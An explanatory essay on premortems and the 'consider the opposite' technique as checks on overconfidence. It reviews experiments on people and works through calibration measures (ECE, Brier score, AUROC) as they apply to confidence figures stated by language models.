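# Premortems and "consider the opposite" as checks on self-assessment in people and language models

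## What the two techniques ask for, and how a self-assessment is scored

A premortem is an exercise in which people assume that a plan has already failed and list the reasons. "Consider the opposite" is an instruction to think of reasons why one's own judgment may be wrong. People tend to be surer of their answers and plans than the results justify, and both techniques are meant to counter the one-sided thinking that leads to this overconfidence. Language models can also report how sure they are of an answer, and they can be given the same two instructions. The hope, for people and models, is that the instructions will bring up reasons that correct their confidence, and that this will lead to better decisions, such as double-checking work that needs it.

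### The two requests

Suppose a buyer is about to sign for a house and is 90% sure that it will be worth more in twenty years. To consider the opposite, she stays in the present and looks for reasons she might be wrong. The town's main employer may leave, the price may already include the new railway station, and she may have heard only from neighbours who sold at a profit. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave the rationale in *Considering the opposite*. They traced several biases in judgment to people's failure to consider possibilities at odds with their current beliefs, a failure that Francis Bacon had noticed first.

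In a premortem, the same buyer imagines that twenty years have passed and the house is worth less than she paid, and she has to explain why. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, use a house purchase to illustrate prospective hindsight, the psychologists' term for explaining a future event as if it had already happened. They expect it to help because people who look back on a failure, even an imaginary one, tend to find causes that do not come to mind when they look forward, though they add that the matter needs more research. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, turned the idea into an exercise in which a team explains what did go wrong, rather than listing what might, as it would in an ordinary critique.

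A buyer who considers the opposite can look for objections, find only weak ones and stay 90% confident. In a premortem, she must explain a failure that the exercise assumes has happened, so she will list causes whether the purchase is sound or bad. Having a list is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that the house is a mistake.

Neither request mentions a confidence level, but advocates expect confidence to change. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, gives a hypothetical example in which a team starts a project 90% sure of success, identifies ten plausible and serious risks in a premortem, and lowers its confidence to 70%. The drop alone doesn't show whether the team's estimate improved. If nine in ten projects of this sort succeed, the original estimate was right and the premortem made it less accurate.

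### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three meanings of "overconfident". Overestimation is rating one's own performance or chance of success too high, as when a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is rating oneself too high relative to others, as when she thinks she had the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate, whether the estimate is high or low. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, the group was too sure, although none of them need have overrated their performance. The house buyer can make all three errors. She can overestimate the chance of a gain, wrongly think she judges houses better than the rival bidders, or be 80% sure of a sale price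 between $250,000 and $275,000 when her knowledge supports only a much wider range.

Overestimating your performance is hard to distinguish from being too sure of a fact in the most common kind of study, where people answer a question and then give the probability that their answer is right. In Moore and Healy's example, the question is whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who says "liqueur, 95%" without good enough reason to be that sure has made both errors, and no analysis of that one figure can separate them. Asking people how many of ten questions they got right reduces the confusion, but most of the figures that people and models give about their own work are probabilities that a single answer is right.

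Moore and Healy also offer an explanation of overestimation that doesn't depend on vanity. Someone who has just taken a quiz has a prior expectation of her score, say five out of ten, and a vague impression of how it went. A sensible guess lies between the two. If the quiz was hard and she scored three, she will guess about four and look overconfident. If it was easy and she scored nine, she may guess seven or eight and look underconfident. Whether her confidence should be raised or lowered can therefore depend on the difficulty of the task, and a remedy that only lowers confidence can make underestimates worse.

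### How a language model comes to state a confidence

A language model continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a number. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token accordingly. A statement of confidence comes about in exactly this way. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, sets out the arithmetic. The prompt asks for an answer followed by a phrase such as "Confidence: 80%". Once the model has written "Confidence: ", the candidates for the next token are the numbers 0 to 100, with logits f₀ to f₁₀₀, and among these candidates the number i has the probability

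qᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₀) + exp(f₁) + … + exp(f₁₀₀)).

The logits depend on all the text in the model's context, including the question, the answer, any reasoning, and the wording of the request. Researchers differ in what they include. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, appends a request for only a probability to the conversation and sends it all back to the same model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model the question, four options and its own earlier answer, forbids any reasoning, and asks it to choose among ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

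When a model is asked to consider the opposite, it writes objections that become part of the context for its next confidence estimate. That estimate can fall because an objection points to a real error, or because a page of doubts makes a lower number the more likely continuation, whether or not any of the doubts is sound. A drop to 60% could have either cause.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a study of the inner workings of three open models, presents evidence that a model evaluates its answer before it states its confidence. The model appears to gather this evaluation from the answer's tokens, store it at the position just after the answer, and retrieve it when it writes the number. The stored evaluation explains much of the variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities do not. If this holds more widely, objections requested after the answer are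 added when the model has already evaluated it.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to its answer, or by showing it the answer, asking whether it is correct and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes an intermediate method, which averages over the digits the model might have written. If the first decimal would be 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and each digit stands for the middle of its range, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.79. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that studies disagree on whether stated figures or token probabilities are better, and that the result can depend on the method of comparison even when the answers are the same. Premortems and "consider the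 opposite" bear most directly on stated confidence, the probability of being right or of succeeding that a person or model reports in words or numbers.

### Four ways to score it

Scoring a self-assessment requires more than one outcome. A single house sale cannot show whether 90% was the right figure, because a loss is still possible at 90%. Suppose there are N judgments, where judgment i has a stated confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1 and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

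Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches success rates. In a well-calibrated set of self-assessments, about 70% of the jobs given 70% confidence succeed. The crudest check subtracts the overall success rate from the average confidence. Psychologists call a positive difference overconfidence in people, and Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) use the term in the same sense for models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

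Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks more closely. It sorts the judgments into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between the success rate (accₘ) and the average confidence (confₘ), and weights each gap by the number of judgments in the group (nₘ):

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|.

The ECE formula takes absolute values, so a reviewer who is 20 points overconfident gets the same score as one who is 20 points underconfident. Michael and colleagues therefore compute overconfidence separately. They group confidences into ten equal intervals, plus an eleventh group for a confidence of exactly 1. With fewer, wider groups, errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a group.

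The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

A reviewer who always says 50% gets 0.25, whatever happens.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a plain reading. Form every possible pair of one success and one failure, and count the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

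AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The score depends only on the order of the figures, so raising or lowering them all by the same amount doesn't change it.

### Ten jobs, four reviewers

Suppose four reviewers estimate the chance that each of ten jobs will succeed, and three of the jobs do. The first reviewer says 80% for every job, the second 50% and the third 30%. The fourth gives 70% to the three jobs that succeed and 40% to the seven that fail.

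| Reviewer | Average confidence minus success rate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every job | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 50% on every job | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 30% on every job | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 70% on successes, 40% on failures | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.139 | 1 |

The 80% reviewer has one group of ten jobs, with confidence 0.8 and success rate 0.3, so the ECE is 0.50. The Brier score is the average of three errors of 0.2² and seven of 0.8², or 0.46. The reviewer who sorted the jobs has two groups. The three jobs at 70% all succeeded, a gap of 0.3, and the seven at 40% all failed, a gap of 0.4, so the ECE is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.37. All 21 pairs of a success and a failure are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1.

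The only reviewer who could tell good jobs from bad ranks third of four by ECE, behind the reviewers who said 30% and 50% for every job. The one who said 30% has a perfect ECE, so lowering confidence equally on every job can perfect calibration without showing which jobs failed. Going from 80% to 30% on every job also improves the Brier score from 0.46 to 0.21. A reviewer can't get below 0.21 without giving some jobs different confidence from others, because one who gives all ten jobs the same confidence c scores (c − 0.3)² + 0.21.

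The difference matters when someone acts on the ratings. Suppose a manager has time to recheck seven jobs. With ratings from any of the three flat reviewers, she must pick at random and will catch 4.9 of the seven faulty jobs on average, while the reviewer who sorted the jobs lets her catch all seven. The sorted ratings are also easy to correct. If the pattern holds over a longer record, she can read "70%" as near certain success and "40%" as near certain failure. She can't separate good jobs from faulty ones by adjusting a flat 30%, which is calibrated only while the success rate stays at 30%. If eight of the next ten jobs succeed, it will be 50 points too low. This is a practical concern for language models, because Michael and colleagues found them overconfident on average but underconfident on the easiest tests.

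AUROC has a limitation too, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. A reviewer who gave 99% to the three successes and 98% to the seven failures would also score a perfect 1, but a manager who approved everything rated above 90% would approve all seven failures. The Brier score for those ratings is 0.67, worse than any in the table.

The same arithmetic applies when a premortem or a request for objections changes a reviewer's mind. After the exercise, the reviewer who said 80% to everything might say 30% for every job. This is a uniform shift, an equal fall in confidence on good and bad work. Or the reviewer might say 70% for the good jobs and 40% for the bad ones. This is an informative shift, a larger fall on bad work than on good. The average fall is 50 points in the uniform case and 31 in the informative one, so an experimenter who measured only how far confidence dropped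 would prefer the first exercise, even though it didn't help the reviewer tell good jobs from bad.

The direct test is to compare how far confidence falls on good and bad work, but this can mislead when the starting figures differ. A reviewer who starts at 90% on good work and 60% on bad, then halves every figure, drops 45 points on the good work and 30 on the bad. The larger drop on good work makes it look as if the exercise misled her, but the ranking of the jobs and the AUROC are unchanged.

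## Asking people to argue against their own judgment

The case for "consider the opposite" assumes that people search their memories selectively. Someone who leans towards an answer mostly recalls things that support it, then decides how sure to be from what she has recalled. She may well know things that count against the answer but has had no prompt to look for them. If overconfidence arises this way, telling her to think harder should do little, because she will recall more support for her answer. Asking her for reasons against it should help more.

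*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) divides answering a question and judging one's confidence into two stages. A person searches her knowledge until she settles on an answer, then reviews the evidence and decides how confident to be. If only the review is one-sided, asking her for objections can lower her confidence but won't change her answer. If the search is one-sided too, asking may also lead her to a better answer. Overconfidence shrinks in both cases, so the drop alone doesn't show whether people got more answers right or just became less sure.

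The same explanation covers anchoring, in which a number people have seen pulls their later estimates toward it. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman showed people a number that seemed to come from a wheel of fortune, asked whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then asked for an estimate. People who had seen 65% guessed 45% on average, and people who had seen 10% guessed 25%. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler and Strack (2000) attribute this to the thoughts that the comparison brings to mind. Someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks considers whether it costs exactly that, which makes her think of expensive cars like Mercedes and BMWs, and she still has them in mind when she gives her own estimate. Looking for reasons why 40,000 is wrong would remind her of some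 cheaper cars.

### Being fair and considering the opposite

Lord and colleagues compared the technique with asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In their first experiment, participants with firm views on capital punishment read research on whether it deters murder. People in this situation usually find fault with whichever study contradicts them. To consider the opposite, participants had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. In the second experiment, participants had to test whether somebody fitted a description such as "extravert", a task in which people tend to choose questions that invite extraverted answers.

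The researchers prompted participants to consider the opposite in two ways, with an explicit instruction and with materials that made the other possibility stand out. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. Participants could tell more easily from the appeal what the experimenter hoped to see, so if they had only been trying to please the experimenter, it should have reduced bias at least as much.

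Neither experiment shows that anyone became more accurate. Lord and colleagues measured how much people's existing beliefs biased their reading of evidence and their choice of questions. They did not measure stated confidence, and they had no correct verdict on capital punishment to compare people's views with.

Encouraging effort and warning people about a bias have failed in other experiments too. Mussweiler and Strack cite experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which anchoring was no weaker when people were offered a prize for the best estimate or warned about the anchor, including the direction of its pull. According to Koriat and colleagues, Fischhoff found that neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about the bias reduced hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that one would have predicted it. He and Slovic then reduced it greatly by having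 people write down how they would have explained the outcome that did not happen.

### Reasons for and against an answer

Koriat and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. People are usually overconfident on questions like these. In earlier work, answers that people rated 90% likely to be right were right only about 75% of the time, and answers they called certain were wrong about 20% of the time.

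In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten questions, choosing an answer to each and giving a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. They then answered ten more of similar difficulty, but before choosing they had to write down every reason they could find for and against each answer, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rate the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, 200 volunteers answered 30 questions without giving reasons. On 30 more, they chose an answer and wrote one or two reasons before giving a probability. One group wrote the best reason supporting its answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

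The table gives each group's results on ordinary questions, then on questions with reasons. The calibration score is the average squared gap between confidence and success rate, so lower is better.

| What people wrote | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reason, for and against both answers | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
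| One supporting reason | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contrary reason | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Overconfidence in the first experiment fell by 6.3 points, of which 2.3 came from lower confidence and 4.0 from more right answers. The Brier score also improved, from 0.246 to 0.209. Writing out all the reasons may therefore have helped people find the right answer as well as making them less confident, although the rise in right answers was not statistically significant with 68 usable participants. Resolution, a component of the Brier score, is larger when success rates differ more from one confidence level to the next. It is the closest the experiment comes to measuring discrimination, and it doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, but this change was not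 significant either.

The advice that only contrary reasons help comes from the second experiment, which supports it only weakly. Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, which is consistent with the idea that people already have such reasons in mind and is evidence against the idea that any extra effort helps. Writing a contrary reason significantly improved the calibration score, by 0.006, but confidence fell by less than one point and the fall in overconfidence was not significant. The group that wrote one reason of each kind improved its calibration score by the same amount, though that change was not significant. These results make it hard to maintain that a contrary reason helps on its own but not alongside a supporting one.

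People also found contrary reasons hard to write. Of the 66 people asked for them, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The researchers excluded these 11, but the calibration result held with them included. In the group that wrote one reason of each kind, the contrary reason was often only a qualification of the supporting one. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, and their calibration did not improve either, so the order of reasoning and choosing doesn't explain why the first experiment worked better. Koriat and colleagues suspected that it worked better because it asked for every reason people could find, though asking for too many reasons can backfire. They said they did not fully understand the result.

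Koriat and colleagues' analysis of the reasons people gave matters most for self-assessment. Confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the first reason for it (a correlation of 0.66) and, less strongly, with the strength of the first reason against the rejected answer (0.39). It was unrelated to the strength of the reasons for the rejected answer (0.00) or against the chosen one (−0.02). On average, people who wrote down a strong objection to their own answer were as sure of it as people who wrote down a weak one. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to produce objections makes people less confident in general, but that they still judge how sure to be of a particular answer by what supports it. On this explanation, producing objections lowers confidence by roughly the same amount for every answer.

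In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, two of whom had worked on the 1980 experiments, worried that the few procedures that had reduced overconfidence might be directive. A directive procedure hints to people how to change their numbers without giving them a better feel for what they know. Asking for a contrary reason hints that the number should come down, and asking for a supporting reason doesn't, so comparing the two groups can't separate better recall from taking the hint. An increase in right answers would be better evidence of recall, because a hint about numbers can't supply the right answer, but the increases were not significant.

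### Car experts and a suggested price

Mussweiler and Strack tested the technique outside the laboratory. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to garages and dealers and asked 60 experts whether a small dent was still worth repairing. The experts were 44 mechanics and 16 dealers, all with more than five years in the trade, and they had the car in front of them. The experimenter told half of them that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks and the other half about 5,000 marks, and asked whether that was too high or too low. Half of each group then gave their own valuation straight away. The rest first heard that a friend thought the price was too low, if it was 2,800 marks, or too high, if it was 5,000, and had to say what argued against the price.

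Without this question, the experts who had heard 5,000 marks valued the car at 3,563 marks on average and those who had heard 2,800 at 2,520, a gap of 1,043 marks. With it, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, and the gap shrank to 347. So the customer's suggested price affected the experts' valuations much less, but the valuations did not clearly become more accurate. An independent expert had put the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Arguing against the suggested price raised the low average towards this range but lowered the high average out of it. The average of the two groups barely changed, from about 3,040 to about 2,960, and stayed below the range.

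Mussweiler and Strack considered whether the question merely freed experts to disagree with a customer. They thought not, partly because valuing a car above the customer's own figure wouldn't offend him, and the question raised valuations in that case too. They also expected experts who produced more objections to move further from the price they had heard. Among those who had heard the high price, more objections did go with lower valuations, but the correlation (−0.39) fell short of the usual threshold for significance. There was no reliable link among those who had heard the low price, who produced only 1.33 objections on average, compared with 2.67 in the high-price group. Mussweiler and Strack didn't address the possible influence of the friend, whose opinion that the price was too high or too low could have moved the valuation even if the expert had thought of no objections.

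Their second study shows more clearly what listing arguments does. Thirty-one students estimated the chances that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated as a candidate, after comparing each with a figure of 20% or 80% that they believed was random. Some listed three arguments for each event, some three against, and some none. Estimates went up after arguments for and down after arguments against, by about half a standard deviation each way, whichever number people had seen. But the gap between people who had seen 80% and people who had seen 20% did not change significantly.

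This kind of push corrects an estimate only if it runs against the error. It did in the car experiment because the experimenter knew which price each expert had heard and chose the question accordingly. Someone working alone usually doesn't know whether her estimate is too high or too low. Mussweiler and Strack thought this favoured considering the opposite, since she need only know that something is influencing her and argue against it. But they conceded in a footnote that if she is mistaken about being influenced, arguing against her first estimate can distort an accurate judgment.

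### Predicting one's own results

Self-assessment is often a forecast of how one's own efforts will turn out, which is some way from judgments about general knowledge or used cars. Hoch (1985) asked business students who were looking for jobs to predict how their search would go. Students who first wrote reasons why they might not get a good result predicted more accurately, while those who wrote reasons why they might did no better than students who wrote none. But the students were too optimistic to begin with, so anything that made them more pessimistic would have brought their predictions closer to the truth.

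The largest test of the idea on professionals found that it did not lower their confidence. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked lawyers in 44 American states to pick a case they expected to go to trial, state the least result they would count as a win, and give the probability of achieving it. They followed 481 of these cases to the end. Some lawyers had to give reasons why they might fall short before naming a probability. Their average confidence was 64.3%, the same as that of the other lawyers. The lawyers achieved their goals in about 57% of cases, and years in practice made no difference to how realistic they were.

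This null result is firmer than most because the study was large. With 212 lawyers in one group and 269 in the other, the margin of error on the difference between the two averages is a little under four points. The study would very probably have detected a fall of about seven points, enough to eliminate the lawyers' overconfidence. It could have missed a fall of one or two points, as Koriat and colleagues saw in their students, but a fall that small wouldn't have helped the lawyers' clients much.

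Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues did find one difference. Among lawyers who put their chances below 45%, those who had given reasons were well calibrated, while those who hadn't were much too pessimistic. But the two groups had stated nearly the same average confidence, 27.8% and 26.4%, and differed in how many won. With only 27 lawyers in one group and 38 in the other, that difference is more likely due to chance than to giving reasons.

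The exercise probably failed with lawyers because it added little to what they had already taken into account. Most of the reasons they gave concerned the facts of the case, the judge or jury, or the witnesses, and only 3.2% concerned the lawyers' own skill or preparation. Litigators spend their working days thinking about weak facts and awkward witnesses. Koriat and colleagues gave the same explanation for why supporting reasons had no effect on their students. Eighteen lawyers in the reasons group declined to give any reason, but that is too few to account for the failure.

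Arguing both sides had no clear effect on Swedish judges. In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) gave professional and lay judges a short assault case in which a witness had recently served a sentence for weapons offences, and asked how much the conviction damaged his credibility. Some of the judges first had to write reasons why it would and why it would not. Of the 143 professional judges who answered without doing this, seven said that the conviction counted clearly or strongly against the witness, and none of the 96 who wrote reasons did. The researchers estimated an 87% probability that the exercise had made professional judges give the conviction less weight, which they called weak evidence. For the 372 lay judges the probability was 38%, so if anything the exercise made them give it more weight.

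Even the favourable half of this result does not show whether the judges became more accurate, because Zenker and colleagues did not decide beforehand what the right answer was. They assumed that the judges would give the conviction too much weight, and counted any fall in its weight as an improvement. They also left out judges in the reasons group who wrote no reasons, which may have removed less careful judges from that group only.

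### Asking what is missing

People who neglect evidence against their judgments may also neglect evidence they don't have. Walters and colleagues tested this in 2017 by asking participants to list what they did not know that would bear on the answer to a trivia question, and then to state their confidence. This reduced overconfidence substantially, and by more than the usual request to consider why another answer might be right.

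Someone who has guessed that the Sabines lived in ancient India needs to know something about them to argue for Rome, and if she knew much about them she would have answered correctly. She needs no such knowledge to notice that she has no idea when they lived or what language they spoke. Someone who knows her Roman history will find few gaps to list and can stay confident. The results of Walters and colleagues support this to some extent. Listing unknowns lowered people's confidence on topics where they had been overconfident, but not on topics where they had been well calibrated or underconfident. A plain hint to lower their numbers would not have had this selective effect.

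Of these experiments on people, this one comes closest to showing an informative shift. But the contrast was between topics, so a person could learn from the exercise that she is weak on geography and strong on sport without getting any better at telling which of her geography answers are wrong. The exercise improved the match between confidence and success but not success itself, since listing gaps in one's knowledge does not fill them.

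### A second estimate

Herzog and Hertwig (2009) used "consider the opposite" to improve people's estimates and did not examine confidence. Participants estimated the dates of historical events. They were then asked to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, consider whether those reasons suggested it was too high or too low, and give a second estimate. The researchers averaged the two estimates.

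The arithmetic explains why this can work. Suppose a treaty dates from 1760. Someone guesses 1740, argues against herself and says 1790. The average is 1765, closer than either guess, because the two errors were on opposite sides of the truth. If her second guess is 1720 instead, the average is 1730, which is worse than what she started with. Over many questions, if both estimates have errors of the same typical size, with no lean to one side, and a correlation of ρ between them, the average squared error of their mean is

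σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2,

where σ² is the average squared error of a single estimate. When ρ is 1 the second estimate repeats the first one's mistakes and averaging gains nothing. When ρ is 0.8 the squared error falls by 10%, and when it is 0.4 by 30%. The instruction to assume that one was wrong is meant to lower ρ by making the second estimate draw on different knowledge.

Vul and Pashler had already shown in 2008 that the average of two guesses from the same person is more accurate than either guess alone, and that the gain is larger if three weeks pass between them, presumably because people forget how they arrived at the first. Herzog and Hertwig reported that their instructions gave a larger gain than simply asking people to guess again. White and Antonakis disputed this in 2013, arguing that the result depends on how one calculates the improvement, and Herzog and Hertwig defended their result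 in a reply. The dispute is about how much the instructions add. The evidence that averaging helps is stronger, and language models can use averaging too, since they can produce many estimates on request.

Accuracy improves in these experiments because the final estimate is a different number from the first guess. The method only works for quantities that can be averaged. A buyer can average two guesses at what a house will be worth, but can't average a decision to buy with a decision not to.

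### Doing it without being asked

In nearly all of these experiments, someone else prompted people to question their judgment, at the right moment and often about the right thing. Mussweiler and Strack asked their car experts for objections, rather than telling them about anchoring and waiting to see whether they would think of objections on their own. Outside an experiment, people have to remember to argue against their own judgment, and training tries to make this a lasting habit.

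In 2019, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested training that taught graduate students to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and overweight evidence that fits what one already believes. The students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, some before the training and others after it. The researchers did not tell the students that they were testing the training, or remind them of it. Students who had already been trained were less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their first idea. Course timetables determined who trained first, which is a weaker basis for comparison than random assignment.

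In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave similar training to experts who contribute to the national risk assessment of an unnamed European country, which covers dangers such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents. They tested more than half of these experts at a conference. The analysts answered questions about how they would test a hypothesis, and the researchers counted a choice as biased if the analyst looked only for evidence that would confirm the hypothesis. The analysts then heard a 15-minute lecture on biases, did a group exercise and answered a second set of questions. The exercise used the same Challenger case that had served as the test in 2019. Both sets of questions were completed by 56 analysts and 116 master's students.

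Bias scores fell by similar amounts in both groups after the training, on questions about national risks and on general ones. Before the training, the analysts were less biased than the students, even outside their own field, which the researchers had not predicted. Both groups were still considerably biased afterward, with averages above 0.35 for the analysts and above 0.45 for the students on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a biased choice on every question.

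Heerma van Voss and colleagues conclude that cheap training of this kind can improve expert judgment in national risk forecasting, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Everyone in the study had the training, so practice on the first set of questions could account for some of the improvement on the second. The analysts answered the second set right after the exercise, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasts. They became better at choosing evidence that could prove a hypothesis wrong, which ought to help them judge the risk of a flood or a war, but the study didn't test whether their forecasts improved.

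The researchers also asked the analysts and students how biased they were compared with other people. Both groups rated themselves less biased than average, before and after the training. These ratings did not correlate with their actual scores, so an analyst who argues against her own judgment only when she suspects bias will often skip the exercise when she needs it.

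## Assuming the plan has already failed

The leader puts a premortem on the agenda, and everyone on the project takes part, including those who are sure the plan will work. It therefore doesn't depend on anyone suspecting their own bias.

### How the meeting runs

In Klein's version, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes everyone independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete. Afterwards the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

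The meeting comes at the start of a project, while the plan is still easy to change. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 guide from EFCOG, a group of contractors that run the US Department of Energy's sites, says people also feel less guilty about naming risks early on, because colleagues could later take them as criticism of their work. The guide also advises inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is more likely to question what the team takes for granted. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, proposes a second session halfway through. Gersick's 1988 study of eight task forces had found that teams change how they work at about that point and are more open to intervention then. Dickinson's evidence for the second session is feedback from 14 executive MBA students.

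Practitioners present the imagined failure in different ways. EFCOG wants the facilitator to describe lawsuits, dismissals and a disgrace so complete that team members avoid each other's eyes in the street. Patty McDermott of MITRE, an American research organisation, learned the method from Klein and recommends an imaginary crystal ball that shows that the project failed but not why. Either way, the team doesn't spend the meeting arguing about how likely failure is, and people can point out a weakness without having to claim that the project is doomed.

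Having people write down their reasons on their own keeps the most talkative from steering everyone else. In ordinary brainstorming, according to EFCOG, the rest of the group tends to follow the talkative people, wander off the subject or start solving the first problem that comes up. EFCOG therefore forbids talking for up to 20 minutes and moves on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. McDermott allows only two minutes, but asks for reasons more specific than "budget, time, or management". Klein particularly wants the reasons that people normally wouldn't mention for fear of being impolitic. At one very large company, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest in it waned when the chief executive retired.

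Each person then reads one reason per turn, because the first speaker might otherwise name everything on the others' lists, and EFCOG wants every member to feel some ownership of the result. Klein has the project manager go first. He doesn't explain why, but a manager who names a flaw in her own plan presumably makes it easier for her staff to name others.

Practice differs most in how the plan is revised. Klein leaves the revision to the project manager after the meeting. EFCOG keeps the whole team in the room to write a remedy under each risk, and gives each member about three sticky notes to place on the risks that worry them most. McDermott ends with two minutes on what each person can do to reduce the chance of a fiasco. The earlier steps only produce a list, so a premortem can affect the project's result only through this step or by helping people notice early signs of trouble because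 they have already imagined them. Klein expects this second effect as well.

Klein gives two cases in which the revision worked. One project was to supply algorithms to military air-campaign planners. In the premortem, a team member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting said that one algorithm would not run easily on some of the laptops used in the field, and would take hours when users needed quick results. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team switched to the shortcut, and the project succeeded. In the other case, a senior executive blamed the imagined failure on a lack of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints during the 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the manager quickly revised the plan.

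The technique's inventor chose these success stories, so they can't show how often it works. In both, someone in the room already knew about the problem and had kept quiet.

### Certainty, hindsight and permission

Klein's announcement makes the failure certain, places the team after it so that they look back on it, and gives them permission to voice doubts. A leader could do any one of these without the others. "This project will fail next year; why?" makes the failure certain but leaves it in the future. "It is next year, and the project may have failed; if it has, why?" looks back without certainty. A box for anonymous criticism gives people permission to voice doubts without changing how they imagine the project.

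Treating the failure as certain should help because an event that has happened must have had causes. Someone told that a project has failed needs an explanation strong enough to account for the failure, whereas if she were asked only whether it might fail, she could decide that it probably won't and stop looking. Looking back is supposed to help her trace events backward from the failure to their beginning. Dickinson describes certainty and looking back together, as a move from thinking about what could happen to working out how something did.

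Premortems may also give people permission to voice doubts they already have. Klein demonstrated the effect of such permission at a masterclass that McDermott attended in 2022. He gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments. Nobody had any. He then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, and hands shot up, including McDermott's. She had noticed that the order of events was odd and assumed that Klein had his reasons. The audience already had objections and needed only a reason to say them aloud. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* likewise suggests that premortems may both unleash the imagination of knowledgeable people and make their doubts legitimate.

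Treating the failure as certain and looking back on it may help a person think of problems she would otherwise miss. Permission to voice doubts affects what she tells other people, so it mainly helps those who didn't already know. A junior engineer who has worried about a problem with the laptops for a month learns nothing by saying so, but her manager may learn a lot. Someone judging her own work alone has no manager to fear and no colleagues to inform, so only certainty and hindsight could help her.

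### The 30% figure

Klein's article cites one piece of research, a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Klein reports that treating an event as past increased people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. *The premortem*, a critical summary of the evidence, compares this claim with the study's actual finding, which was that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, including how many were correct.

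A premortem that produces 30% more reasons for failure may not identify 30% more of the real causes. Suppose a team lists ten reasons why a product launch might fail, and would list thirteen in a premortem. The launch fails, and four of the ten reasons turn out to be real causes. If the three additional reasons are fanciful, the team would identify the same four causes with the premortem, and the share of the list worth acting on would fall from 40% to 31%. If all three are real, the team would identify seven causes, a gain of 75%. The result could also fall anywhere in between. The longer list can still be useful, since a manager who checks every item loses only some time on the false ones.

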